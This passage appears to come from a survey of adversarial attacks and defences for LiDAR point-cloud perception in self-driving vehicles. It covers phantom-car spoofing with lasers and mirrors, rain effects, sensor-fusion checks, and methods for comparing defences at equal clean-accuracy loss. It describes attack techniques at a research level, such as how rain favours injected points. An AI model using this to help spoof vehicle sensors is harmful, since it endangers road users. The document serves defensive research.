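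The full method was also slow, taking 2.1 seconds per scan on a server with a graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 29 metres. Merging nearby points beforehand cut this to 0.7 seconds but reduced detection accuracy to about 87% of its original level. The method also missed phantoms placed against a real object, because it clustered their points with the object's. *ADoPT* describes this as harmless because the vehicle has to avoid the real object anyway.

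### Checking that a box contains points

A detector can report a phantom even when nobody has injected any points. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues laid a mirror sheet flat on the road. The mirror reflected the laser away from the sensor and left a hole in the scan that looked like the shadow of a car. PointPillars reported a car in every scan taken from 10 metres away and in 98% of those from 15 metres, but in none from 5, 20 or 25 metres.

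The cause lies in the training data. KITTI's annotators drew boxes around cars they could see in the camera image, even if the laser had barely hit them. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 have no points and about 10% have ten or fewer. Detectors trained on these labels can learn that an empty patch sometimes means a car. The attack failed against PointPillars trained on nuScenes or Lyft, whose annotators label only objects with points, and became much weaker after the team relabelled KITTI the same way.

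BBValidator checks that something inside each box reported by the detector reflected the laser. It raises the floor of the box slightly to exclude the road surface, counts the remaining points, and discards the box if there are too few. In tests on 111 scans in which a mirror had fooled the PointPillars detector, raising the floor by 5 cm and requiring at least eight points reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0%. Without raising the floor, the minimum had to be 19 because some road points were also counted.

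On clean KITTI scans, the average precision for cars was 77.29% without the check, and no setting changed it by more than about 0.013 percentage points. In most cases it rose slightly, because the check also discarded some ordinary false detections. But when Kobayashi and colleagues combined PointPillars with a camera, they noticed that higher minimums sometimes made PointPillars miss real vehicles. The camera still found them, so the combined system did too. Average precision on KITTI evidently does not reflect these misses, perhaps because the detector seldom finds cars with so few points.

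The loss would probably be greater with a sensor that has fewer beams than KITTI's 64. In the simulation by Capraru and colleagues, the real car had 37 to 46 points, which is not far above a minimum of 19, and another car could easily hide part of it.

BBValidator therefore works against mirrors with little downside, but it doesn't work against lasers. A phantom made of 60 or 200 injected points passes the check, and so does one of 20 points if they lie inside the box. Relabelling the training data removes most of the mirror problem without any check, though the stricter labels help a vehicle keep track of cars that briefly disappear from view.

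### Agreement with the camera

A laser aimed at the LiDAR does not put a car into the camera image, so comparing the two sensors should expose the phantom, but much depends on how the vehicle combines them. Kobayashi and colleagues used a system that accepts an object if either sensor detects it. The camera detected no car in any of 80 scans with the mirror, but the combined system still reported one in the 33 scans where PointPillars did.

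In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested stricter combinations against an attacker who has planted malicious code in the LiDAR to alter its data. This attacker can control the points more precisely than one using a laser, but still cannot tamper with the camera.

In many vehicles, a tracking program follows each object from scan to scan and scores how likely it is to be real. A detection that fits the object's expected path raises the score. A missed detection changes it by ln(1 − P), where P is the sensor's usual chance of detecting such an object. If the camera normally detects 90% of cars, each miss lowers the score by 2.3 points. If each LiDAR detection adds 3 points, a phantom car that the camera never detects still gains 0.7 points per scan, and the vehicle eventually treats it as real.

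The first remedy is a disagreement monitor, which keeps a separate score for each sensor and rejects an object once the gap between the two scores exceeds a threshold. In this example, the gap grows by 5.3 points per scan.

The monitor can miss a false distance, because a camera image shows an object's direction much better than its distance. An attacker can take the points of a real car 30 metres away and slide them along the line of sight to 10 metres. The moved points still match the car in the image, so both scores stay high. Hallyburton and colleagues therefore built another design that estimates each object's 3D position from the camera image alone, tracks each sensor's objects separately, and then compares the tracks.

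The table shows the percentage of scenes in which an attack made the vehicle detect a danger that did not exist, first for 36 KITTI scenes and then for 135 nuScenes scenes.

| Design | Phantom car | Real car moved closer | Old scans replayed in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | 97 / 100 | 65 / 67 | 36 / 32 |
| Ordinary camera–LiDAR fusion | 56 / 36 | 60 / 57 | 44 / 23 |
| Fusion with disagreement monitor | 25 / 22 | 35 / 41 | 17 / 14 |
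| Separate 3D tracks | 3 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 2 |

Separate 3D tracks give the best protection in every column. The paper says this design keeps dangerous incidents below 5% for all attacks, but the rate for reversed scans is 14%.

Both designs reject an object that only one sensor sees, even if the object is real and an attacker has deleted it from the LiDAR data. This is their main drawback, and the safety figures leave it out because they count only imaginary dangers. Under such a deletion attack on KITTI, ordinary fusion lost an extra 0.06 real objects per scan, because the camera often made up for the LiDAR. The monitor lost an extra 0.42 and the separate tracks an extra 0.43. Separate tracks also miss somewhat more real objects when there is no attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues name as a remaining concern.

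A vehicle could respond to a disagreement by slowing gently instead of deleting the object. That would limit the harm from a wrong decision, whether the object is real or a phantom, although an attacker could then slow traffic at will.

Spoofed points can also mislead the software that locates the vehicle by comparing scans with a map. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without using light, so they can reveal a jump in estimated position that the vehicle never made.

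### Rain

Most of these checks assume a dry road. Rain weakens the laser light in both directions, and a film of water on the road reflects light away from the sensor. Capraru and colleagues cite measurements in which 0.53 mm of water halved the maximum range of a VLP-16. In another of their comparisons, more than 90% of the ground points beyond 12 metres disappeared in heavy rain.

CARLO needs those ground points to detect that the laser passed through a phantom. On wet roads, at most about 10% of the points in the frustum lay behind phantoms placed 10 metres or more away. With 20 or fewer injected points, the share was usually zero. The share for genuine objects can reach about 70% or more, so CARLO easily accepts such phantoms. Shadow-Catcher failed in a similar way, because the dark patches on a wet road looked like the shadows it checks for. The method that searches for hidden objects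 reported phantoms as real objects that someone had hidden.

These failures depend more on water on the road than on falling rain, so they could last long after a shower ends. A defence that monitors only the rain sensor would miss this.

The evidence is weaker for checks over time. Capraru and colleagues argue that ADoPT and 3D-TC2 must perform worse in rain because the number of points on an object fluctuates, but they did not test either method in rain. At 13 metres, for example, a car returned 50 to 100 points, depending on the rain. The argument is plausible, particularly for false alarms, since a car that drops out of several scans and then returns could look like one that has suddenly appeared.

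BBValidator could also delete real cars in rain. In simulated moderate rain, a real car 20 to 24 metres away returned only 7 to 24 points to the 16-beam sensor, which can fall below a minimum of 19. Rain also spoils the mirror attack that BBValidator is meant to stop, because drops on the sheet scatter light back to the sensor. Comparing LiDAR with a camera avoids the problem of missing ground points, but heavy rain can also blur the camera image.

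Capraru and colleagues also claim that rain lets attackers succeed with fewer points. Their attack, Rain-Reaper, uses an evolutionary search to find the few positions that most influence the detector. Between 10 and 15 metres, it needed about 20 points in heavy rain, but no more than that in clear weather. The number fell to two only beyond 20 metres, and 20% of those attacks succeeded with the 16-beam sensor in heavy rain.

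Rain weakens a real echo more than a fake pulse, because the echo crosses the rain twice and the fake pulse only once. In the rain model that Capraru and colleagues use, an echo from 20 metres away in rain of 30 mm per hour keeps about 5% of its dry strength, while light that travels that distance once keeps about 21%. Fake points can therefore remain strong in a scan that has lost many real ones. Rain does make the attack harder in one respect, because the spoofer has to pick up the LiDAR's pulses through it.

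## Measuring the accuracy lost on clean inputs

A defence has to process every input, because nobody knows in advance which ones an attacker has changed. Any accuracy it loses on clean inputs therefore affects ordinary use all the time, while its protection matters only during an attack. In driving, much of this loss consists of false alarms and wrongly rejected boxes. Studies count these differently, so their figures are harder to compare than those for single objects.

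Jung and colleagues measured clean accuracy with eight defences on the same three networks, using scans from the cleanest version of ScanObjectNN. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, with the accuracy lost in brackets. Adversarial training here uses one shifting attack, and hybrid training uses three attacks.

| Defence | PointNet, ModelNet40 | PointNet, scans | PointNet++, ModelNet40 | PointNet++, scans | DGCNN, ModelNet40 | DGCNN, scans |
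|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 86.5 | 90.1 | 87.4 |
| SRS | 86.1 (1.5) | 78.3 (2.1) | 87.4 (1.7) | 85.5 (1.0) | 79.3 (10.8) | 76.4 (11.0) |
| SOR | 86.3 (1.3) | 79.7 (0.7) | 88.1 (1.0) | 85.3 (1.2) | 87.5 (2.6) | 86.7 (0.7) |
| DUP-Net | 85.5 (2.1) | 79.1 (1.3) | 88.0 (1.1) | 86.2 (0.3) | 54.2 (35.9) | 77.2 (10.2) |
| IF-Defense | 84.8 (2.8) | 43.3 (37.1) | 86.8 (2.3) | 46.6 (39.9) | 86.9 (3.2) | 53.2 (34.2) |
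| CausalPC | 84.6 (3.0) | 75.7 (4.7) | – | – | 84.2 (5.9) | 82.8 (4.6) |
| Adversarial training | 85.9 (1.7) | 79.3 (1.1) | 88.5 (0.6) | 85.5 (1.0) | 88.8 (1.3) | 87.3 (0.1) |
| Hybrid training | 86.6 (1.0) | 79.1 (1.3) | 88.9 (0.2) | 85.8 (0.7) | 88.2 (1.9) | 85.7 (1.7) |
| APC | 86.6 (1.0) | 80.6 (−0.2) | 87.8 (1.3) | 86.4 (0.1) | 87.4 (2.7) | 87.8 (−0.4) |

Seven of the 46 losses exceed 10 percentage points, and the other 39 are below 6. SRS and DUP-Net account for four of the seven, all on DGCNN, and IF-Defense on scans accounts for the other three. Testing only PointNet on ModelNet40 would show losses between 1.0 and 3.0 points and miss the seven large ones. Zhou and colleagues reported a loss of about 2% for DUP-Net on PointNet, which doesn't indicate how much accuracy DUP-Net loses on DGCNN.

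The DUP-Net result on DGCNN is unlikely to be one team's error, because Wu and colleagues measured 53.5% and Naderi, Etemadi and colleagues (2022) measured 54.1% in *LPF-Defense*. However, the later teams may have reused earlier code, so the measurements may not be independent.

### Where the accuracy goes

The simplest cause of clean loss is thinning, because networks become less accurate with fewer points, some much more than others. In Wu and colleagues' test with 600 of 1,024 points missing, PointNet performed well and DGCNN badly, while accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points on RS-CNN and 16.1 on PointNet++. Wang and colleagues found that DGCNN still gives reasonable results with half of its points but deteriorates sharply below 512. SRS with the usual setting leaves 524, just above that limit. But the setting varies between papers. In *AdvPC* (2019), SRS drops only 10% of the cloud,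 so a clean loss for SRS is hard to interpret without the number of points dropped.

A filter can also do damage by removing only a few points, if they make up the part that identifies the object. SOR, for instance, can discard points on thin parts such as chair legs.

Even if the defended cloud still shows the object clearly, it may look unlike anything in the training data. This mismatch depends on both the network and the defence, and training can remove it. Repair methods can also move points towards the wrong shape, and a learned repair may alter clouds that need no correction. When Jung and colleagues trained APC without clean examples, PointNet lost 2.0 percentage points of accuracy on clean ModelNet40 inputs, compared with 1.0 when they included some.

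Four checks help to separate these causes:

1. Count the points that the filter removes from clean clouds, class by class. Classes with thin parts should stand out if SOR is erasing those parts.
2. From each cloud, drop the same number of points at random. Any accuracy that the filter loses beyond this comes from its choice of points.
3. Retrain the classifier on defended clouds and test it on defended clouds. The accuracy that returns was lost to mismatch, and the rest reflects information that the defence destroyed.
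4. For a repair, measure how far the repaired clean cloud lies from the original, and look at which labels the classifier now confuses.

Suppose a network scores 90% on untouched clouds, 89% after points are dropped at random, 87% after a filter removes the same number of points, and 88.5% after retraining on filtered clouds. The filter lowers accuracy by three percentage points, one because the clouds have fewer points and two because of which points it removes. Retraining recovers half of that loss.

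Existing benchmarks can supply part of this measurement. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (2022) introduced ModelNet-C, which separately tests the random removal of points and the loss of whole local clusters, each at five levels of severity. A network that stays accurate when points are removed at random but not when clusters are lost needs a filter that keeps small parts of objects. *Robustifying Point Cloud Networks by Refocusing* (2023) describes the benchmark's usual summary score as combining all seven of its corruptions, so the separate results are more useful here.

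Comparing studies gives a rough idea of how much accuracy retraining can recover. *The art of defense* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) found that IF-Defense lowered PointNet's clean accuracy from 88.5% to 84.2%, a loss of 4.3 percentage points. When Wu and colleagues trained PointNet on both original and repaired clouds, the loss was only 0.8 points. If the PointNet in the first study was trained on original clouds alone, as is usual, most of its loss comes from the mismatch between the original clouds it was trained on and the repaired clouds it was tested on.

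Retraining might also explain why SOR barely lowered DGCNN's accuracy in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification Models*, by Li, Xu and colleagues. Accuracy was 91.03% without the filter and 91.00% with it, but the team doesn't say in the main text whether it retrained the network. In the same paper, clouds crafted to fool PointNet barely affected DGCNN, which classified 89.2% of them correctly, but only 39.1% when SOR filtered them first. That gap suggests that implementation details matter, perhaps including how the code refills a cloud to its original size after removing points.

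IF-Defense seems to fail on scans because it repairs them towards the wrong shape. All three networks lost between 34 and 40 percentage points, even PointNet, which doesn't use neighbour links and tolerates changes in density well. But such a large loss isn't inevitable, since Naderi and colleagues measured a fall from 79.2% to 76.4% for PointNet with IF-Defense on ScanObjectNN. They describe a larger test set than Jung and colleagues used, but the two tests were probably similar, because their undefended accuracy matches the usual result on the cleanest version of ScanObjectNN and is far above the usual result on the hardest.

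The difference may lie in how the data was prepared. Wu and colleagues trained the repair network on objects turned only about the vertical axis, so a scan stored with another axis pointing up, or scaled differently, would be unlike its training data. Naderi and colleagues may also have trained PointNet on repaired scans. A loss of 37 percentage points on clean inputs could come from mismatched axes or scale, so it is worth checking both before attributing the loss to the method.

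### Why DGCNN suffers where PointNet does not

Wu and colleagues attribute DUP-Net's effect on DGCNN to the density of the repaired cloud, which changes how much of the object a point's 20 nearest neighbours cover. If the points lie evenly on the surface, 20 neighbours cover about 2% of the object in a cloud of 1,024 points, 3.8% when SRS leaves 524 points, and 0.5% when DUP-Net outputs its maximum of 4,096. PointNet doesn't use neighbours, so the change in density hardly affects it.

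Results from other networks fit this explanation. In Wu and colleagues' tests, PointConv, which also relies on links between neighbouring points, lost 9.8 percentage points of accuracy with DUP-Net. RS-CNN also uses neighbouring points but can adjust for their density, and it lost only 1.8 points.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that small patches are not harmful in themselves. They trained a DGCNN on 1,024 points with only five neighbours per point, which makes the patches about as small as those after DUP-Net. It still reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for 20 neighbours. The problem is probably that patch size changes between training and use. When they doubled both the points, to 2,048, and the neighbours, to 40, to keep the patch density the same, accuracy rose slightly.

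This makes the hypothesis easy to test without retraining. One can thin DUP-Net's output evenly back to 1,024 points, or raise DGCNN's number of neighbours to 80. For SRS, the number would be lowered to ten. If DGCNN's accuracy recovers, density was the cause; otherwise, the upsampler must be distorting the shape in a way that PointNet tolerates.

DUP-Net lowered DGCNN's accuracy by 35.9 percentage points on ModelNet40 but by only 10.2 on scanned objects. A network trained on scans has seen unevenly spaced points and may have learned to rely less on spacing. That training evidently did not help much on the version of ScanObjectNN that includes bits of background. Jung and colleagues found that DGCNN with DUP-Net classified only 53% to 56% of those clouds correctly under five attacks that add or shift points, while SOR kept accuracy at 82% or 83%.

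The clean loss can differ even between networks with the same name. SRS lowered PointNet++'s accuracy by 1.7 percentage points in the 2026 table but by 5.8 in Wu and colleagues' tests. Wu and colleagues used a version that groups points at a single scale, and a version with several scales would probably lose less accuracy when points are removed. A clean loss measured on someone else's classifier is therefore only a guide, and measuring it again on one's own takes a single pass over the test set.

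### Defences that seem to cost nothing

Zhang, Dong and colleagues propose IT-Defense, which randomly shuffles the points before each classification. The classifiers are designed to give the same output regardless of point order, so shuffling should not change their predictions. PointNet's clean accuracy was 88.49% with and without the defence.

The claim that IT-Defense loses no accuracy on clean inputs is sound for PointNet, the only network in the paper's clean comparison, because shuffling the points never changes PointNet's output. For the same reason, shuffling a finished adversarial cloud doesn't correct its wrong label. Order can matter slightly for PointNet++, because some implementations start from the first point in the list when choosing neighbourhood centres.

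IT-Defense makes attacks harder to construct by shuffling the points. An attacker who optimises a cloud needs to know how each point affects the output, and will shift the wrong points unless they undo the shuffle. In the paper's tests, the success rate of one iterative targeted attack on PointNet fell from 98.9% to 0.5%, although a more careful attack, GeoA3, still succeeded 32% of the time. However, an attacker with a copy of the network can switch the shuffling off, craft the cloud and submit it. Zhang, Dong and colleagues concede in their conclusion that adversarial clouds made on the original model can transfer well to IT-Defense.

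Other reports of no clean loss depend on what the researchers measured. Naderi and colleagues smooth away a cloud's fine detail and train the classifier on a mixture of smoothed and original clouds. PointNet's clean accuracy rose from 88.4% to 91.8%. They smooth the attacked clouds before classifying them, but apparently tested clean accuracy on unsmoothed ones. The evidence is that PointNet++, when trained only on smoothed clouds, scored lower on clean clouds (76.2%) than on attacked ones (83.3%), which had been smoothed like its training data. A deployed system would have to smooth every cloud, and the paper's clean figures do not show how much accuracy that would lose.

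The choice of baseline can also turn a loss into a gain. In tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, ordinary training gave PointNet a clean accuracy of 88.8%. Their own strategy, which adds attacked clouds and mixtures of two objects to the training data, gave 89.5%, an apparent clean loss of −0.7 percentage points. But training with mixtures alone gave 90.8%, and measured against that network the clean loss is 1.4 points. Mixing objects improves accuracy even without a defence, so the fair baseline is the best-trained undefended network.

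### Which differences are larger than chance

A test set is a sample of the objects that a classifier might meet, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. For an accuracy p measured on n objects, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For an accuracy of 87% on ModelNet40's 2,468 test objects, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, roughly ±1.3 points, which is as large as the accuracy PointNet loses on clean inputs when SOR is applied.

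That doesn't mean the loss is doubtful, because both measurements use the same objects. If a test set happens to contain many hard chairs, they lower the accuracy with and without the defence. A paired test removes this shared effect by looking only at objects where the two results differ. Call b the number of objects that the network gets right without the defence and wrong with it, and c the number for which the reverse holds. The clean loss is (b − c)/n, and McNemar's test compares the difference with its expected random variation:

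z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance. SOR's loss of 1.3 percentage points amounts to 32 objects. If the filter makes 60 right answers wrong and 28 wrong answers right, z is 3.4 and the loss is clearly real. If those counts are 200 and 168, the net loss is the same but z is only 1.7. Published tables report only the net loss, so readers can't tell which case applies. Researchers could show which one does by releasing the predicted label for every test object.

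By this standard, many rankings in the clean-accuracy table are uncertain. APC beats SOR on PointNet by 0.3 percentage points, or about seven objects. That difference would count as real only if the two defences' results differed on no more than about a dozen of the 2,468 objects. The uncertainty is greater on ScanObjectNN, whose cleanest version has only about 580 test objects, so the standard error at 80% accuracy is 1.7 percentage points. With APC, PointNet classifies one more of these scans correctly than it does undefended (80.6% against 80.4%), and DGCNN classifies two more. These results support the view that APC causes little loss of accuracy on scans, but not that it improves clean accuracy.

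McNemar's test accounts only for chance variation from the choice of test objects. Retraining a network from new random weights also changes its accuracy, and random defences such as SRS give different answers each time they run. A careful comparison would repeat the training several times and average a random defence over several runs. Losses of 36 or 37 percentage points are far too large for chance to explain, so they can be established without these repeats.

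### Losses that the average hides

Overall accuracy weights every test object equally, so common classes dominate, whereas mean class accuracy weights every class equally and is usually lower. For DGCNN on ModelNet40, Wang and colleagues report 92.9% overall and 90.2% by class. A defence that misclassified every object in a class of 20 would lower overall accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, but mean class accuracy by up to 2.5. With so few objects, a smaller loss in one class is hard to measure. It helps to choose the at-risk classes in advance, such as those with thin legs or poles, and test them as a group.

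Objects far from a LiDAR sensor return few points, so an average over dense clouds doesn't measure accuracy on them. Wu and colleagues' thinned clouds are a rough substitute for these distant objects. The table shows by how many percentage points SOR reduced accuracy on clean clouds, compared with the undefended network on equally sparse clouds.

| Network | 1,024 points | 424 points | 224 points |
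|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.5 | 1.0 | 11.3 |
| PointNet++ | 2.4 | 24.5 | 6.9 |
| DGCNN | 2.9 | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| PointConv | 1.2 | 14.2 | 14.4 |
| RS-CNN | 1.0 | 13.4 | 20.5 |

A filter that barely lowers accuracy on full clouds lowered the accuracy of PointNet++ by about 25 percentage points at 424 points, whereas IF-Defense raised it from 73.3% to 86.4%. The filter caused smaller losses for PointNet++ and DGCNN at 224 points only because their accuracy without it was already low, at 29.9% and 16.6%. Training on sparse clouds would probably reduce the losses, and real distant objects differ from randomly thinned ones because their points lie in widely spaced rows and only on the side facing the sensor. Even so, the accuracy lost on clean inputs should be measured separately for dense and sparse objects.

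Classification tests also start with an object that has already been detected. In a driving scene, a defence can cause missed detections, which average precision may not reflect, as with BBValidator. Recall for each class and distance range would show them.

Accuracy doesn't measure the delay a defence adds. By Jung and colleagues' timings, a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres while DUP-Net repairs one cloud and 44 metres while IF-Defense does. One way to include this delay is to set a deadline and count late answers as wrong. With a deadline of 0.1 seconds, the time between two scans of a typical sensor, both methods would have a clean accuracy of zero at these processing speeds.

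## Comparing defences at equal clean loss

Most defences have a setting that controls their strength, such as the number of points SRS drops or the α in SOR. A stronger setting usually protects better but loses more clean accuracy. If a study runs every defence at its default setting, the defence that performs best may just be the one with the strongest default.

The invented figures below give the adversarial accuracy, in per cent, of two filters at four levels of clean loss.

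| Clean loss (percentage points) | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58 | 60 |
| 1 | 70 (default) | 66 |
| 2 | 79 | 72 |
| 4 | 82 | 77 (default) |

Filter A is 5 points ahead of filter B when both may lose 4 points of clean accuracy, and 7 points ahead when both may lose 2. B is better only when the allowed loss is about half a point or less. A table of default results would instead show B ahead, 77% to 70%.

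*PointCA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for completion networks, which fill in the missing parts of a scan. The study shifted points so that the network would complete the scan as a different object, then tested three filters. SOR left the smallest error relative to normal on all four networks and at all three attack strengths. But it raised the error on clean scans by 8% to 20%, while the other two filters raised it by less than 4%. One of those two drops every point whose average distance to its neighbours exceeds a fixed threshold. With a lower threshold it would remove more points and might protect as well as SOR, so the results don't show which rule is better for selecting points to remove.

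### A matching procedure

A matched comparison gives every defence the same allowance of clean loss before comparing protection:

1. Choose the clean loss that the application can tolerate, for example 1 percentage point.
2. Set aside validation data, meaning labelled clouds that are in neither the training set nor the test set.
3. Try a range of settings for each defence on the clean validation clouds, and discard those that lose more than the limit. From the rest, choose the setting that does best against attacks on the validation clouds.
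4. Freeze the settings.
5. Attack the test set, and report both adversarial accuracy and clean loss on it.

A defence may stay below the limit on clean loss, because losing more clean accuracy does not always improve its accuracy on attacked clouds. When SRS drops too many points, accuracy falls on both attacked and clean clouds.

ModelNet40's standard split has no validation set, so researchers have to set aside validation clouds from the 9,843 training objects before training the classifier. A network is usually more accurate on objects it trained on, so a filter may appear to barely reduce accuracy on them.

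Defences can be matched only roughly on validation data. Suppose that, among 1,000 validation clouds, a filter causes 20 new errors and corrects 10 existing ones. Its clean loss is 1 percentage point, with a standard error of √30/1,000, or about 0.5 points. Two defences that look equal on this set can therefore differ by half a point or more on the test set, so clean loss is reported again in the last step.

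The retraining rules also have to be the same for every defence. Retraining the classifier on defended clouds can recover much of the clean loss, so a defence tested with a retrained classifier has an advantage over one tested with the original.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) studies laser attacks that mislead the software a vehicle uses to locate itself, and includes a detector for them. It chose the detector's weights and decision threshold in one experiment and kept them fixed for every sequence in the next. With these settings, the detector had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.97 on two independent sequences. These figures are more trustworthy than the detection rates in *ADoPT*, which chose its clustering settings separately for each attack.

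### How PointGuard and PointCert were matched with their rivals

The papers on both certified voting defences include a comparison at similar clean accuracy. In *PointGuard*, Liu and colleagues kept their method at its default of 16 points per sample and set the noise of randomised smoothing to σ = 0.5, because this gave the two methods similar clean accuracy.

*PointCert* followed the same approach. It kept its own method at 400 parts and searched for settings that gave the two rivals similar accuracy without an attack: σ = 0.25 for randomised smoothing and k = 256 points per sample for PointGuard.

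Randomised smoothing thus ran with half as much noise in the later study, and PointGuard with 16 times as many points per sample. The clouds were also denser, with 10,000 points instead of 2,048, but PointGuard's samples still grew from 0.8% of the cloud to 2.6%. PointCert's clean accuracy was probably harder to match, so both other methods needed weaker settings. Settings matched for one comparison therefore apply only to that comparison. Zhang and colleagues report that PointCert also did better when all the methods used thinned clouds like those in earlier studies.

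The methods are matched only at PointCert's default clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also tried very small samples for PointGuard, which raise its tolerance but lower its clean accuracy, but they kept PointCert at 400 parts. If that loss were acceptable, PointCert could use more parts, which would raise its tolerance too, so the test doesn't show which method would be ahead at the lower clean accuracy.

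The two studies also match the defences on certified accuracy at zero altered points, which differs slightly from clean accuracy. PointGuard abstains when its random samples don't establish a clear winner, and this counts as an error even if the leading label is right. PointCert counts all its votes exactly and never abstains. Matching on this measure therefore pushes PointGuard towards samples with more points, which weaken its guarantee. The effect is probably small, because with 10,000 samples PointGuard abstains only on clouds where the leading label is ahead by less than about five percentage points. Another concern is that *PointCert* mentions no validation set for the search.

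### Trade-off curves

Plotting each defence's adversarial accuracy against clean loss shows how the defences compare at every level of loss. If one defence's curve is higher everywhere, that defence is better at any clean loss. If the curves cross, as they do between 0.5 and 1 point in the invented example, the choice depends on how much clean loss the user can accept.

Zhou and colleagues tested SRS and SOR on PointNet over a range of settings. Against shifted points, PointNet was 16 percentage points less accurate with SRS, even at its best setting, than with SOR at its default.

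SOR and SRS had almost the same reported results at their default settings against the attack that adds points under a Hausdorff limit, but SRS lost more clean accuracy. SOR therefore probably defends better at equal clean loss.

A plot comparing defences needs clean loss on its horizontal axis, but some published sweeps use a different quantity. *PWAVEP* varies the shares of points that its wavelet method deletes and smooths. It plots accuracy under attack and the distance between the repaired and original clouds. These plots help in choosing a setting for the method, but they don't show how much clean accuracy each setting loses.

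### Equal false-alarm rates

Some defences reject suspect inputs instead of changing them, and these are best compared at the same false-alarm rate. In the tests of dense phantom cars described earlier, 3D-TC2 with the PointPillars detector caught slightly more attacks than *ADoPT* but flagged far more clean scans. A fair comparison would adjust 3D-TC2 to flag fewer scans until its false-alarm rate fell to *ADoPT*'s 4.5%, and it would then probably miss more phantoms.

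A defence that rejects whole clouds can also be compared with a filter by converting its false-alarm rate into clean loss. Suppose a network has 89.2% clean accuracy and a detector rejects 5% of the clean clouds that the network classifies correctly. If every rejection counts as a wrong answer, the clean loss is 0.05 × 89.2, or about 4.5 percentage points.

For defences that delete points from a driving scan, the equivalent is the share of real points they delete by mistake. *MirrorGuard* (2026), a defence against phantoms that appear behind a mirror, removed 96.31% of the phantom points in nine recordings. It also wrongly removed 483 of the 22.9 million other points, or about 0.002%, but most of the 22.9 million were nowhere near a mirror and so were unlikely to be removed. In the region behind the detected mirrors, it wrongly removed 48 of 33,906 points, or 0.14%, which is nearly 70 times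 the overall rate. Two defences with the same overall rate could therefore remove very different shares of the real points in the region at risk, so it is better to match them on their rate in that region.

### Random removal as a control

A filter can improve accuracy on attacked clouds by finding the injected points or merely by thinning the cloud. Removing the same number of points at random, which also helps to explain clean loss, can separate these two effects. Suppose an attacked network scores 5% without a defence, 40% after random removal and 80% with the filter. Thinning then accounts for 35 of the 75 percentage points gained, and the filter's choice of which points to remove accounts for the other 40.

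Zhou and colleagues used SRS as a control in a slightly different way. For shifted points, they treated the 4% that had moved furthest as adversarial, which is 41 points in a cloud of 1,024. They then measured

p = adversarial points removed / all points removed

Random removal should give a p of about 4%, and SOR's p was usually higher than SRS's. Zhou and colleagues infer that SOR removes more adversarial points, but this follows only if both filters remove the same number of points. At its usual setting, SRS removes 500 points, including about 20 of the 41 adversarial ones. SOR would remove 139 points if the neighbour distances were normally distributed, and its p would then have to exceed 14% for it to remove more adversarial points than SRS.

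For the same reason, SRS is not a proper control for SOR in most published tables. Dropping 139 random points would leave all ten injected points in place in 23% of clouds, but this almost never happens when SRS drops 500.

The control removes as many points as the filter, but their clean losses can still differ. A filter that tends to delete chair legs, for example, could lose more clean accuracy than random removal of the same number of points. A user choosing between SOR and SRS therefore still needs the comparison at equal clean loss, and the control helps to explain its result.

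### Two filters that happen to match

Published tables sometimes happen to include defences with nearly equal clean loss. Jung and colleagues' tests on ModelNet40 include several such defences. The table gives each one's clean loss in percentage points and its accuracy in per cent under two point-injection attacks, one that adds single points and one that adds clusters.

| Defence | PointNet: clean loss | Single points | Clusters | DGCNN: clean loss | Single points | Clusters |
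|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| SRS | 1.5 | 81.5 | 74.7 | 10.8 | 80.9 | 66.7 |
| SOR | 1.3 | 80.9 | 84.3 | 2.6 | 87.2 | 86.0 |
| DUP-Net | 2.1 | 82.4 | 83.3 | 35.9 | 52.3 | 52.9 |
| IF-Defense | 2.8 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 3.2 | 87.1 | 85.5 |
| CausalPC | 3.0 | 84.4 | 84.3 | 5.9 | 84.4 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial training | 1.7 | 85.1 | 80.7 | 1.3 | 87.3 | 84.0 |
| Hybrid training | 1.0 | 84.3 | 84.2 | 1.9 | 78.4 | 78.9 |
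| APC | 1.0 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 2.7 | 86.9 | 86.8 |

On PointNet, SOR loses 0.2 percentage points less clean accuracy than SRS, or about five test objects, so their results are directly comparable. They perform about equally against single points, where SRS leads by 0.6 percentage points (about 15 objects). Against clusters, SOR leads by 9.6 percentage points (about 237 objects), which is far more than chance could explain. A stronger setting can't explain the lead either, because SOR loses no more clean accuracy than SRS.

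On DGCNN, SOR is ahead by 6.3 percentage points against injected single points, but SRS has a clean loss 8.2 percentage points larger. With SRS, DGCNN scores 80.9% under this attack and 79.3% on clean clouds, so SRS removes almost all of the attack's effect, and the damage it does to every cloud is what limits its accuracy. The attacked clouds may score slightly higher because they start with more points. If SRS dropped fewer points, it might match SOR, or it might leave too many injected points in place, and finding out would require a test at that setting.

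Even on DGCNN, SRS fails to stop much of the cluster attack. Accuracy with SRS is 12.6 points lower against clusters than on clean clouds, compared with 1.5 points lower with SOR. A weaker SRS setting would reduce the clean loss but leave more of each cluster.

SRS and SOR also have similar clean losses on the cleanest version of ScanObjectNN, at 1.0 and 1.2 points respectively with PointNet++. Accuracy against single points is 85.5% with SOR and 82.7% with SRS, and against clusters it is 85.2% and 66.9%. SOR's lead against single points is uncertain because it amounts to only 16 of the 583 test objects, but its lead against clusters is clear.

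On PointNet, APC and hybrid training both lose 1.0 point of clean accuracy, but APC is 2.1 points ahead against each attack. On DGCNN, APC and SOR have nearly the same clean loss, and they differ by less than a point against either attack. A DGCNN user concerned only with these two attacks therefore has little reason to train APC instead of running SOR alone.

### Defences without a dial

Matching clean loss is harder when a defence cannot be adjusted after training. Examples are adversarial training and the method of Alonso and colleagues, which trains a network to give stable predictions when a shape changes slightly. Both can be made weaker or stronger, but each change requires retraining the network.

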